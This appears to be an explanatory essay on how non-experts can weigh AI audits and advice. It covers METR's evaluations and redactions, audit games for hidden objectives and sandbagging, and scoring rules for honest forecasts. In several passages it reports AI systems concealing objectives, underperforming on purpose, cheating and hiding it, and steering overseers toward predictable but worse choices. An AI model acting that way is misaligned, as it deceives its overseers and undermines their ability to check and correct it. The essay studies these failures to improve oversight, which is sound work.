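The companies could decide which of their non-public information appeared in the report, but had no right to approve the report itself. In a redaction statement, METR said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is useful to non-experts, who can't see the missing material but can learn whether someone who has seen it thinks it matters. METR admits that this judgement was subjective and that it has a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

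Each company could also withdraw without any public notice until it approved the use of its information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. The four remaining companies may therefore not be typical of those METR approached, though this doesn't make METR's findings about them less reliable.

These terms did not become standard. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, OpenAI supplied updated answers to the questionnaire, and METR again needed its approval to publish the post. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither.

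By then Anthropic had agreed to much deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. METR published the team's findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Because of the redactions, readers had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust than in earlier exercises.

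The access did let METR catch something outsiders would have missed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but most readers would have assumed a figure further below two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

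### Checking what companies assert

An auditor can agree with a company's conclusion but reject its argument, so a reader who sees only the verdict can miss most of what is useful in the review. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research, and relied partly on a survey about how the model was used. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

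In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that talk of verifying companies' claims is premature because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to first produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists would still have to trust that investigators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves and tell careful investigators from overly friendly ones. An overseer without expertise would benefit indirectly, as jurors do when the opposing side has its own doctor. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, though, Anthropic's redactions showed how much of the best evidence a company may want to withhold.

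Lawmakers have done more to punish false statements by AI companies than to have them checked. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers to fine companies that supply misleading information, and to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks developers of the riskiest models to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators.

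A company can promise to use an auditor without saying how much the auditor will check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this clear. They range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier companies and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. Accountants' reports already distinguish stronger from weaker assurance in their wording, and a similar label would help non-experts see how much of an AI audit rests on the company's word. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

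A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Many engineers draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it below and the evidence at the bottom. An assumption appears as an oval marked "A", attached to the part of the argument that needs it, so readers can see what the assumption supports. The oval also means that the writers have deliberately offered no evidence for that statement.

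Such a diagram of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report would show OpenAI's confidential information beside the six-month forecast, and its assertion about undisclosed techniques beside the measured time horizon. An overseer could then see which conclusions to drop if an assertion proved false. But a neat diagram might make the argument look more complete than it is, since the diagram shows only the assumptions its authors thought of.

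### Would the audit have found a flaw?

Someone who reads a favourable audit needs to know whether the auditor would have found a flaw if the system had one, and whether the published report would have mentioned it. Researchers have studied the first question by planting flaws and asking people to find them.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in AI training, even where the grader's scoring was flawed. For example, the grader favored recipes with chocolate, even where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams who didn't know what was wrong had three days to investigate. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three found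 the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

Three successes out of four suggest a detection rate of 75%, but four teams looking at one model is very little data. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. The difference in access may matter more than the average. METR lists access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its written reasoning, but not to its internal workings or training data. METR didn't look for a hidden objective or assess the model's alignment (whether its aims match what its developers intend). If it had, it would have worked from OpenAI's assertions about training, whereas the successful teams had the training data.

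Newer tests have produced lower and more varied rates. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had an AI agent audit the same flawed model. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations, and pooling many investigations raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, covers 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it doesn't disclose when asked. Audit success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a rate from one kind of flaw may not apply to another.

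The effect of the detection rate is easiest to see with whole numbers. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 have a serious flaw, and suppose that auditors never raise a false alarm. If audits catch 75% of flaws, 75 of the flawed systems get a bad report and 25 get a clean one. All 900 sound systems also get a clean report. The chance that a system with a clean report is flawed is therefore 25 out of 925, or 2.7%. If audits catch only 25% of flaws, it is 75 out of 975, or 7.7%. In general, for a detection rate d:

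P(flaw | clean report) = P(flaw) × (1 − d) / [P(flaw) × (1 − d) + P(no flaw)]

At the AI agent's 13% detection rate, a clean report would reduce the risk only from 10% to 8.8%. The remaining risk also depends on the starting risk. If half of all systems were flawed, a clean report from an audit that catches 75% of flaws would still leave a 20% risk. The overseer has to get the starting risk from a source other than the audit.

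Real auditors raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team try to identify which ones did. The second team could not do so reliably, and its most promising method also made some honest models look suspicious. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are flawed, and auditors catch 75% of the flawed systems but also wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. The chance that a system with a clean report is flawed is then 3.0%, compared with 2.7% if there were no false alarms. But 90 sound systems get a bad report along with 75 flawed ones, so more than half of the bad reports are wrong.

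The auditor must also be able to publish what it finds. If companies redacted one in five of the flaws that auditors found, so that those reports looked clean, 40 of 940 clean reports would be wrong, or 4.3%. If the same companies silently withdrew instead, their systems would have no report, so the error rate among clean reports would stay at 2.7%, but the public would not know that anyone had examined those systems.

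An overseer can ask an auditor how often its methods catch known flaws when it has the same access as in the real audit. METR has published such rates for two of its monitors, 79% for deliberate underperformance and 95% for known examples of cheating. Both rates come from examples that people had already identified or created, so the monitors may catch new kinds of flaws less often.

METR faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, which reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have become better at hiding it.

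## Paying advisers for honest conditional predictions

An overseer who can't follow an adviser's reasoning can often still observe the outcome. Councillors who know nothing about engineering can tell whether a dam is still leaking a year after a repair, and they can calculate a Brier score for the engineer's prediction. If a proper scoring rule sets the engineer's pay, the councillors don't have to judge the engineer's character or arguments. The method also suits AI systems, since developers already train them by scoring their answers. It could remove an adviser's reasons to distort what they know, but it can't make an ignorant adviser knowledgeable, and uninformed experts can pass some tests of forecasting skill.

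The council wants to ask about several options and then act on the answers, but it will only see the outcome of the option it picks.

### How a lie can improve the score

Suppose the dam is leaking and the council can afford only one of two repairs. The engineer believes that repair A has a 60% chance of stopping the leak and repair B has a 10% chance. The council will pick whichever repair looks more likely to work, then use the Brier score to grade the engineer's forecast for that repair.

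If the engineer is honest, the council picks A, and the engineer's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If the engineer reports 5% for A and an honest 10% for B, the council picks B, and the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The lie lowers the engineer's expected loss by 0.15 and cuts the council's chance of a working repair from 60% to 10%. The council never learns whether A would have worked, and the only forecast it can check, the one for B, was honest.

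The lie earns the adviser more because a near-certain failure, like a near-certain success, is easier to predict than an outcome close to a coin toss. An adviser who can influence the choice therefore gains by steering the overseer towards predictable options, including predictably bad ones.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single prediction can be right, because a prediction above 70% triggers the care that lowers the risk to 20%, while a prediction of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.13 and leaves the patient without extra care. Any higher prediction would save most of these patients but have an expected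 loss of at least 0.41.

Conditional predictions remove the contradiction, since 90% without extra care and 20% with it can both be true. But the predictor now scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and, falsely, an even higher figure with it. The hospital then withholds the care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if it had answered honestly. An AI system could come to give such answers without anyone intending it, for example if developers kept whichever versions of a model scored best.

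Decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed, have a similar problem. Traders bet on the outcome of each option, the overseer picks the option with the best price, and the organisers cancel all bets on the others. Suppose the market correctly gives repair A a 60% chance but gives B 70%, and that it pays traders for improving the Brier score of its prices. If a trader who knows B's chance is only 10% corrects the price, the council picks A and cancels the bets on B, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader instead lowers B's price only to 61%, the council still picks B, and the trader expects to earn 0.6² − 0.51², or about 0.1.

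Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm seem to have been the first to point out such problems, in 2010. They proved that if an overseer always takes the option that looks best in a single adviser's report, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the overseer chooses the best option. A symmetric rule bases the score on how much probability the adviser gave to what happened, regardless of whether that outcome was good or bad.

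The case with two outcomes shows why. Under a symmetric, strictly proper rule, an honest adviser expects the same score for an option with a 10% chance of success as for one with a 90% chance, and a worse score for one with a 50% chance. The adviser therefore always has a reason to steer the overseer from an option with a 50% chance to one that will probably fail. Replacing the Brier score with another symmetric rule doesn't help. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the score is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome. The adviser expects −0.69 for honesty about an option with a 50% chance of success, but can raise this to −0.56 by steering the overseer to one with a 25% chance.

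### Choosing at random and reweighting the scores

The lie about repair A is safe because the council will never test it. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues proposed that the overseer give every option some chance of selection and divide the score by that chance. If φ(a) is the probability of choosing option a, f(a) is the forecast for it, and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the adviser's loss is:

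(f(a) − y)² / φ(a)

The council might promise to choose the better-looking repair with probability 95% and the other with probability 5%. The engineer's forecast for the second repair is then scored only one time in twenty, but when it is, its loss is multiplied by twenty. These effects cancel, so the engineer's expected loss is the same as if the council tried both repairs and scored both forecasts. If the engineer is honest, the expected loss is 0.24 + 0.09, or 0.33. Reporting 5% for A adds (0.6 − 0.05)², or 0.3025, raising the total to 0.6325.

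Random choice is not enough without the division. With unweighted scores, the engineer would expect a loss of 0.23 from being honest and 0.11 from lying, because the council would rarely test the false forecast.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, give the general formula for scores that work with a randomised decision rule. If the adviser reports a table Q of probabilities, and the overseer picks option i and sees outcome o, the score must be:

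S(i, o) = G(Q) − G′(Q) : Q + G′(Q, i, o) / D(i)

Here D(i) is the probability of choosing option i given the report, G is a convex function and G′ is its slope (strictly, a subgradient). The colon means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The weighted Brier score is one instance, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. An adviser paid by this formula earns nothing for accuracy about an option that the overseer will never choose.

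To keep the engineer honest, the council must sometimes choose the worse repair, which lowers its overall chance of success from 60% to 57.5%. It could make this reduction smaller by choosing B only one time in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score by a thousand. Even at one time in twenty, payments are erratic. Once in 200 cases, the council picks B and it works, and an honest engineer then incurs a loss of 16.2, about 49 times the expected total loss.

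Committing to a random choice is harder when an option could be disastrous. A council can promise to choose between two repairs by rolling dice, but few people would believe a promise to blow up the dam if the dice selected that option. An adviser who doubts the promise is free to lie about that option, or to describe a good option as equally disastrous. Hudson adds that the formula requires the exact probability of choosing each option, which a human overseer may not know, and that training an AI system on very rare choices takes enormous amounts of data.

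These objections are weak when the options are harmless and the choice recurs often, as with the layout of a website. The method also elicits honest probabilities for every option and works with markets. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated a decision market in which the scores allowed agents to learn to solve a contextual bandit problem. This is a repeated choice in which the best option depends on the circumstances and the chooser sees only the result of the option taken.

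### Advisers who care about the decision

So far the engineer has cared only about the score. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers an adviser who also has a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor consults a weather forecaster who is related to the owner of a banquet hall. The mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain looks likely, rent the hall.

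Suppose the mayor pays the forecaster $100 × (1 − (f − y)²) and rents the hall if the forecast is above 40%. She doesn't know that the hall's owner will give the forecaster $5 if she rents it. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%. An honest report has an expected payment of $79. A report of 41% lowers the expected payment from the mayor by $1.21 but brings in the owner's $5, for an expected total of $82.79.

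If the mayor knows about the $5, she can deduct it from the payment whenever she rents the hall. The forecaster then expects $77.79 for the lie and $79 for the truth. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty the best policy in this setting has the same form:

Payment = proper score − adviser's benefit from the decision that the forecast leads to

The mayor doesn't have to reveal her 40% threshold. She can promise to deduct the value of whatever she decides, and the forecaster only needs to learn what she decided.

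The forecaster might refuse to take part, hoping that the mayor will rent the hall anyway. To be certain of preventing this, the mayor must pay enough that an honest forecaster always expects to gain at least as much from the payment and the resulting decision together as from their favorite decision alone. In the worst case, she must pay the whole difference between the forecaster's best and worst outcomes. Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to the overseer's.

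The mayor may also know only roughly how much the forecaster stands to gain. If she knows each benefit to within an amount δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if she always deducts the same point in the range, such as the bottom. Suppose she knows the owner's payment is between $3 and $5, and deducts $3. A forecaster who really gets $5 can still gain $2, which is enough to motivate a lie of up to 14 percentage points. This tempts only forecasters who believe the chance of rain is between about 26% and 40%. The harm is limited, because the mayor is almost indifferent between the two venues when the chance of rain is near her threshold.

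The mayor finds out whether it rained no matter where she holds the ceremony. Boutilier sets aside cases like the two repairs, in which the decision determines which forecast anyone can check. If the engineer were also biased, the council would have to deal with that bias as well as a forecast it can't check.

### Giving the adviser a share in the result

Othman and Sandholm's proof covers only rules that treat good and bad outcomes alike. An overseer who is willing to say which outcomes are good can pay the adviser more when they occur. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) identify all the payment rules of this kind that reward both an honest recommendation and an honest prediction. All of them amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the overseer's project.

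For example, the council could offer the engineer 1,000 shares that each pay $1 if the recommended repair works. The price rises steadily from nothing for the first share to $1 for the last. If the engineer thinks A has a 60% chance of working and recommends it, the engineer buys the 600 shares that cost less than 60 cents. These cost $180 in total and have an expected payout of $360, so the expected profit is $180. If the engineer instead recommends B, which has a 10% chance in the engineer's view, the engineer buys only 100 shares and expects to make $5. The engineer therefore recommends A, and the council can work out the 60% estimate from the number of shares sold.

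The council now always follows the recommendation and never chooses at random, but it learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything except the best option and its expected value to the overseer. If the only outcomes are success and failure, that expected value determines the probability of each. But a council that also cared about cost and delay could not use the scheme to get honest probabilities for each combination of success, cost and delay.

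This is again because any extra reward for accuracy makes predictable options attractive. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome. Under the version of the Brier score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, where higher is better, an honest adviser expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

When there are several experts, no expert can be allowed to profit if the project fails. That rules out short-selling, which traders use to bet that a price is too high. The overseer also can't pay experts according to how far they move the group's estimate, as prediction markets do. In general, an expert whose information turns out to be worthless still expects to be better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing each expert's reward on the likely value of their information, judged before anyone hears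 it, but a non-expert may find that hard to estimate.

### Two advisers in competition

Hudson keeps a symmetric rule and adds a second adviser. Each adviser gives a forecast for every option, and the overseer scores both forecasts for the option taken. An adviser's final score is their own score minus the rival's, or minus the average of the rivals' scores if there are several. The scores always add up to zero. With the Brier score and two advisers, the first adviser's expected score, where q is the true probability, is:

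(f₂ − q)² − (f₁ − q)²

The term q(1 − q), which made repair B attractive, cancels out. A predictable option helps both advisers equally, so neither gains by steering the council towards it.

The council also needs a rule for disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option. The table shows the engineer's expected score against a rival who honestly reports 60% for A and 10% for B.

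| Engineer's report | Repair the council picks | Engineer's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 10% (honest) | A | 0 |
| A 5%, B 10% | A | −0.3025 |
| A 60%, B 90% | B | −0.64 |

The lie that used to raise the engineer's score by 0.15 now lowers it by 0.3025, because the council still picks A based on the rival's forecast and then checks the engineer's forecast against the outcome. If the engineer exaggerates B's chances enough to change the decision, the council picks B and the outcome tests the exaggeration. If both advisers reported 5% for A, either could switch to 60%, get A chosen and expect to gain 0.3025 while lowering the other's score.

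Hudson's theorem applies to two or more advisers. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports in which no adviser could do better by changing only their own, the overseer takes the option they would have chosen with full knowledge, and every adviser reports honestly about that option. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, and concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident when developers train AI systems.

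The guarantee for options not taken is weaker. Advisers gain nothing by lying about them, but usually lose nothing either. A rival can punish a lie only by exaggerating the option's merits enough to get it chosen over the best one. Suppose a third repair, C, has a 55% chance of success. An adviser who reports less than 50% for C takes a risk, because the rival could report just over 60%, get C chosen and still be closer to the truth. For repair B, with its 10% chance, any report from 0% to 60% is safe. The council can therefore trust reports on close runners-up, but not on options far behind.

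An overseer who needs honest forecasts for more options can choose at random among the acceptable ones. With one adviser, every option must have some chance of being chosen, but with two competing advisers, the overseer can exclude the disastrous options and still get honest forecasts for the rest. In theory, the overseer could get honest forecasts for every option without randomizing by always choosing one on which the advisers disagree, if there is one. In practice, tiny errors would create disagreements everywhere, so the choice would have little to do with which option was best.

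The options also have to be specific. If the council asks only about "repairing" or "replacing" the dam, advisers can still use their forecasts to influence which repair it later picks. There may be many specific options, but the overseer can split them into two groups, ask which group to choose from, and repeat with the chosen group. With 1,024 options this takes ten comparisons, and Hudson proves that advisers have no incentive to manipulate the earlier answers.

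### What happens when the advisers disagree

The theorem assumes that all advisers know the true probabilities. This is a strong assumption, because people often consult a second adviser in case the first missed something.

Suppose the rival sincerely forecasts a 30% chance for A and 50% for B, but the engineer knows the true chances are 60% and 10%. If the engineer is honest, the council picks A, and the engineer expects to beat the rival by 0.09, the square of the rival's 0.3 error on A. If the engineer instead reports 5% for A, the most favourable forecasts are the rival's 30% for A and 50% for B, so the council picks B. The rival's error there is 0.4, so the engineer expects to win by 0.16. Competition removes the reward for steering the council to predictable options, but an adviser can still gain by steering it to options the rival misjudges.

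Two copies of one AI model should have almost the same beliefs, and Hudson tested that case in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the probabilities, and a simulated overseer was more likely to take actions with better forecasts. Hudson trained models to predict the outcomes and deliberately let the training reward them for influencing the overseer's choice.

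Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the action the overseer took, because they steered the overseer towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the overseer's results both kept rising. This was true whether a model competed against an identical copy or against a version with parts of the network randomly switched off, which made their predictions differ slightly.

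In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the overseer. Competition between slightly different versions removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training that no longer rewarded it. This is encouraging, but random differences between copies of one network are much smaller than the differences between two experts with separate sources. The simulated overseer also took each action some of the time, which makes lies easier to catch. Hudson reports no major change when the overseer considered only the better half of the actions. The experiments did not involve language models or human overseers.

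### Could a single adviser do nearly as well?

Caspar Oesterheld objected that the second adviser adds little in an early version of the proposal. With a decision scoring rule, one adviser will already reveal the best option and its expected value. Competition adds honest probabilities for each possible outcome of that option, but an overseer with two advisers could get these more simply by dividing the work. The first adviser recommends an option, and the overseer pays in proportion to how well things turn out. The second predicts the outcomes of that option, and the overseer scores the predictions with an ordinary proper scoring rule. Neither adviser can gain by lying, even when they have different information.

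The proposers replied that Oesterheld's first adviser needs a reward based on the overseer's values, which people find very hard to write down. If developers could specify those values properly, they could train an AI system to pursue them directly and wouldn't need predictions. The proposers thought it safer for a person to choose after seeing the predicted outcomes.

Oesterheld answered that an overseer using his method doesn't need to write down any values in advance and only has to judge the outcome that occurs. With competing advisers, the overseer has to compare predictions covering every possible outcome of every option. He worried that AI systems would find options whose predictions look good to people but which may not be good options. He later conceded that competition has the advantage of also working for overseers who care about the spread of possible outcomes and not just the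 average value, though he didn't think this advantage mattered much.

Oesterheld's division of work seems better for the council, because anyone can see whether the leak has stopped and two engineers will rarely know exactly the same things. *Joint Scoring Rules* has a stronger case when the overseer can't judge the result even afterwards. It makes the related point that an outcome might change what the overseer values or their ability to report it, which would give the first adviser a reason to bring about such a change.

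### When the overseer's own rule causes the distortion

Overseers often use a single forecast to decide whether to let the adviser act. For example, an AI agent might report how likely a software update is to succeed, and the overseer might approve the update only if that probability is high enough. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, show that the best possible approval rule for such cases will normally cause the adviser to stop reporting honestly.

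In their model the agent knows the probability p that its action will succeed and reports r. It receives a proper score with weight β, and approval is worth γ to it. Under the Brier score the agent picks the r that maximises:

γ × (chance of approval given r) − β × (r − p)²

The overseer wants to approve every action whose chance of success is above a break-even point. Suppose a successful update earns $10,000, a failed one costs $30,000 and refusing changes nothing. The break-even point is then 30,000 / (10,000 + 30,000), or 75%.

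If the chance of approval rose linearly with the report, most agents would exaggerate by the same amount, and the overseer could subtract it. But such a rule would approve some bad updates and refuse some good ones. To separate them cleanly, the overseer needs a rule that rises sharply somewhere, which gives agents just below the rise a reason to exaggerate. Suppose γ/β is 0.04 and the overseer approves every report of at least 75%. An agent whose update has only a 55% chance can report 75% at a cost of 0.2² = 0.04, which is exactly what approval is worth, so the overseer ends up approving updates with chances as low as 55%.

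Lovén and Tarkoma's remedy is to raise the bar until an agent exactly at the break-even point would only just find it worthwhile to reach it. Under the Brier score:

Required report = break-even point + √(γ/β) = 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95

An agent with an 80% chance now reports 95% and gets approval, since exaggerating lowers its expected score by only 0.0225. An agent with a 70% chance would lose 0.0625 by doing the same, so it reports honestly and the overseer refuses. The overseer approves exactly the right updates even though many reports are false. The formula for the approval threshold depends on the scoring rule, but a suitable threshold exists for every strictly proper rule as long as approval isn't worth too much to the agent. In this example the limit for γ/β is 0.0625. Above that, some agents below the break-even point would gain by reporting 100%.

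The overseer could also raise the chance of approval gradually, as long as the rise is steep enough. If something limits the steepness, the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall, so a small shortfall causes little loss. Charging the agent exactly γ for approval, another form of Boutilier's deduction, would restore honest reports but not improve decisions.

The threshold rule gives the overseer good decisions but poor information. A report of 95% could come from an agent whose actual estimate of success is anywhere between 75% and 95%, so it is a poor basis for planning for failures. To set the threshold, the overseer must also know how much the agent values approval compared with accuracy, and an overseer who underestimates this will approve bad updates. The model also requires scoring the agent whether or not the overseer approves the action, so someone would have to test a rejected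 software update separately to find out whether it would have worked.

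## Finding the conditions and outcomes that matter to the decision

Scoring rules reward an adviser for accuracy only on the questions asked. Suppose the council asks which repair is more likely to stop the leak, and the engineer correctly says repair A. The engineer also knows that repair A would block the channel that carries floodwater past the dam, but the council didn't ask about floods. The engineer's answer is honest and earns the full reward, but the council chooses a repair that makes the dam more dangerous. To prevent this, the council would need to get the engineer to raise important questions it hasn't asked, and answer them.

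### Asking what would change the answer

The easiest method is to ask the engineer, "What could you learn that would make you recommend something else?" This is better than asking which assumption would change the answer most if it were wrong, because the largest change in the risk may not affect the decision. On the original figures, the risk of failure is 3.8%. Finding a leak would raise it to 15%, and ruling one out would lower it to 1%. If the council lowers the water whenever the risk exceeds 2%, it will do so at 3.8% anyway, so only ruling out a leak would change its decision.

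An overseer can partly check an AI system's answer to this question. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a way to do this for simple classification tasks. A model labels a text, such as a film review, and then rewrites it so that the label should change. The same model then labels the rewritten text in a new conversation, where it can't see its first answer, to test whether the label does change. The paper concludes that models' accounts of what would change their answers are unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) adds that users often find such explanations convincing.

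A council using an AI adviser could do the same by starting a new conversation and asking again with the assumption changed. It can't do this with a human engineer, who will remember the first answer and may want to appear consistent. The test shows only whether the answer changes, and a non-expert may not know whether it should have.

### Assuming the plan has failed

People who support a plan are often reluctant to mention its weaknesses. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007, a leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, and they share the reasons one at a time until the list is complete. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for imagining that an event has already happened and then explaining it. In one of Klein's examples, a member of a team designing software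 for military planners stayed silent until the premortem, then revealed that the software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

The council could run a premortem without knowing any engineering, by telling the engineer, "It is next year and the dam has failed. Explain why." But Collins, in *The premortem*, calls the academic literature on the technique "thin" and corrects the best-known statistic about it. Klein wrote that prospective hindsight makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. In the 1989 experiments he cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people gave about 30% more reasons, but the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

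The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. A panel of senior academics scored the results. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the surprises that had occurred in the real project. Since these participants had relevant experience, the result is a reason to ask advisers for a premortem, but it doesn't show that a council could find the risks alone.

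Other experiments measured confidence in a plan. In 2010 Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Students who imagined that it had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Losing confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, as they often do, but it is a mistake if the plan is good.

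A premortem can also lead people to make excuses. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but people tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were also no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An engineer might blame the imagined collapse on record rainfall. The council could then ask the engineer to assume that the rain was normal and the mistake was in the engineer's own calculations.

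The evidence for AI systems is mixed. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that combined imagined scenarios with a premortem. The prompt improved the models' average score by only 0.004, which was not statistically significant. *SIMMER* (2026) reported better results for planning. When researchers told GPT-5.4 to go through a set of possible failures before writing a plan, it made an average of 1.48 fewer errors per plan across 100 tasks. Irreversible errors, which had averaged 0.55 per plan, fell by 0.18, or about a third. This prompt specified what to check, so it gave the model more help than a premortem's instruction to assume failure would. A planner can also avoid a failure it foresees, while a forecaster still has to estimate how likely the failure is.

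*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt in which the model supposes that the consensus forecast was much too high and explains why, then does the same for a forecast that was much too low. For an overseer, this seems better than considering only failure, which could make any adviser too pessimistic. In response to another of the paper's prompts, the model lists factors that are both uncertain and likely to change the forecast a lot.

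### Questions that would move a forecast

Forecasting researchers have turned that last request into a procedure. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would significantly change this estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new estimate at the end of each branch. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, though for some events that probability assumed that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

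The researchers turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would think about extinction if it did or didn't happen. These answers determine the question's value of information, which measures how much the forecaster expects to learn from the answer. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives a formula, in which c is whether the event happens and u is the outcome of interest:

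Value of information = sum over all combinations of P(c, u) × log [P(c, u) / (P(c) × P(u))]

The value is zero if the event has no bearing on the outcome. For the dam, learning whether there is a leak is worth 0.046 (using base-2 logarithms). Suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake that would certainly destroy the dam. Learning that the earthquake will happen would raise the risk from 3.8% to 100%, far more than finding a leak would, but the question is worth only 0.0047 because the answer will almost certainly be no. An engineer who is asked only which assumption matters most might say earthquakes, even though the council would learn roughly ten times as much by sending a diver to look for leaks.

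McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their interview questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, scoring each question's value as a percentage of the maximum. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.34%, while the best website question scored 0.28%. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant.

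The websites' questions were fairly easy to beat, because users had not chosen them to be informative about extinction. Only eight people rated the questions, and their predictions of how they would change their minds may prove wrong. The method also takes a lot of work, requiring more than 20 interviews. Language models might reduce that work. The forum post describes a small contest in which half the people wrote questions and the other half judged them without knowing who had written them. On average, the judges found questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 more informative than those written by people.

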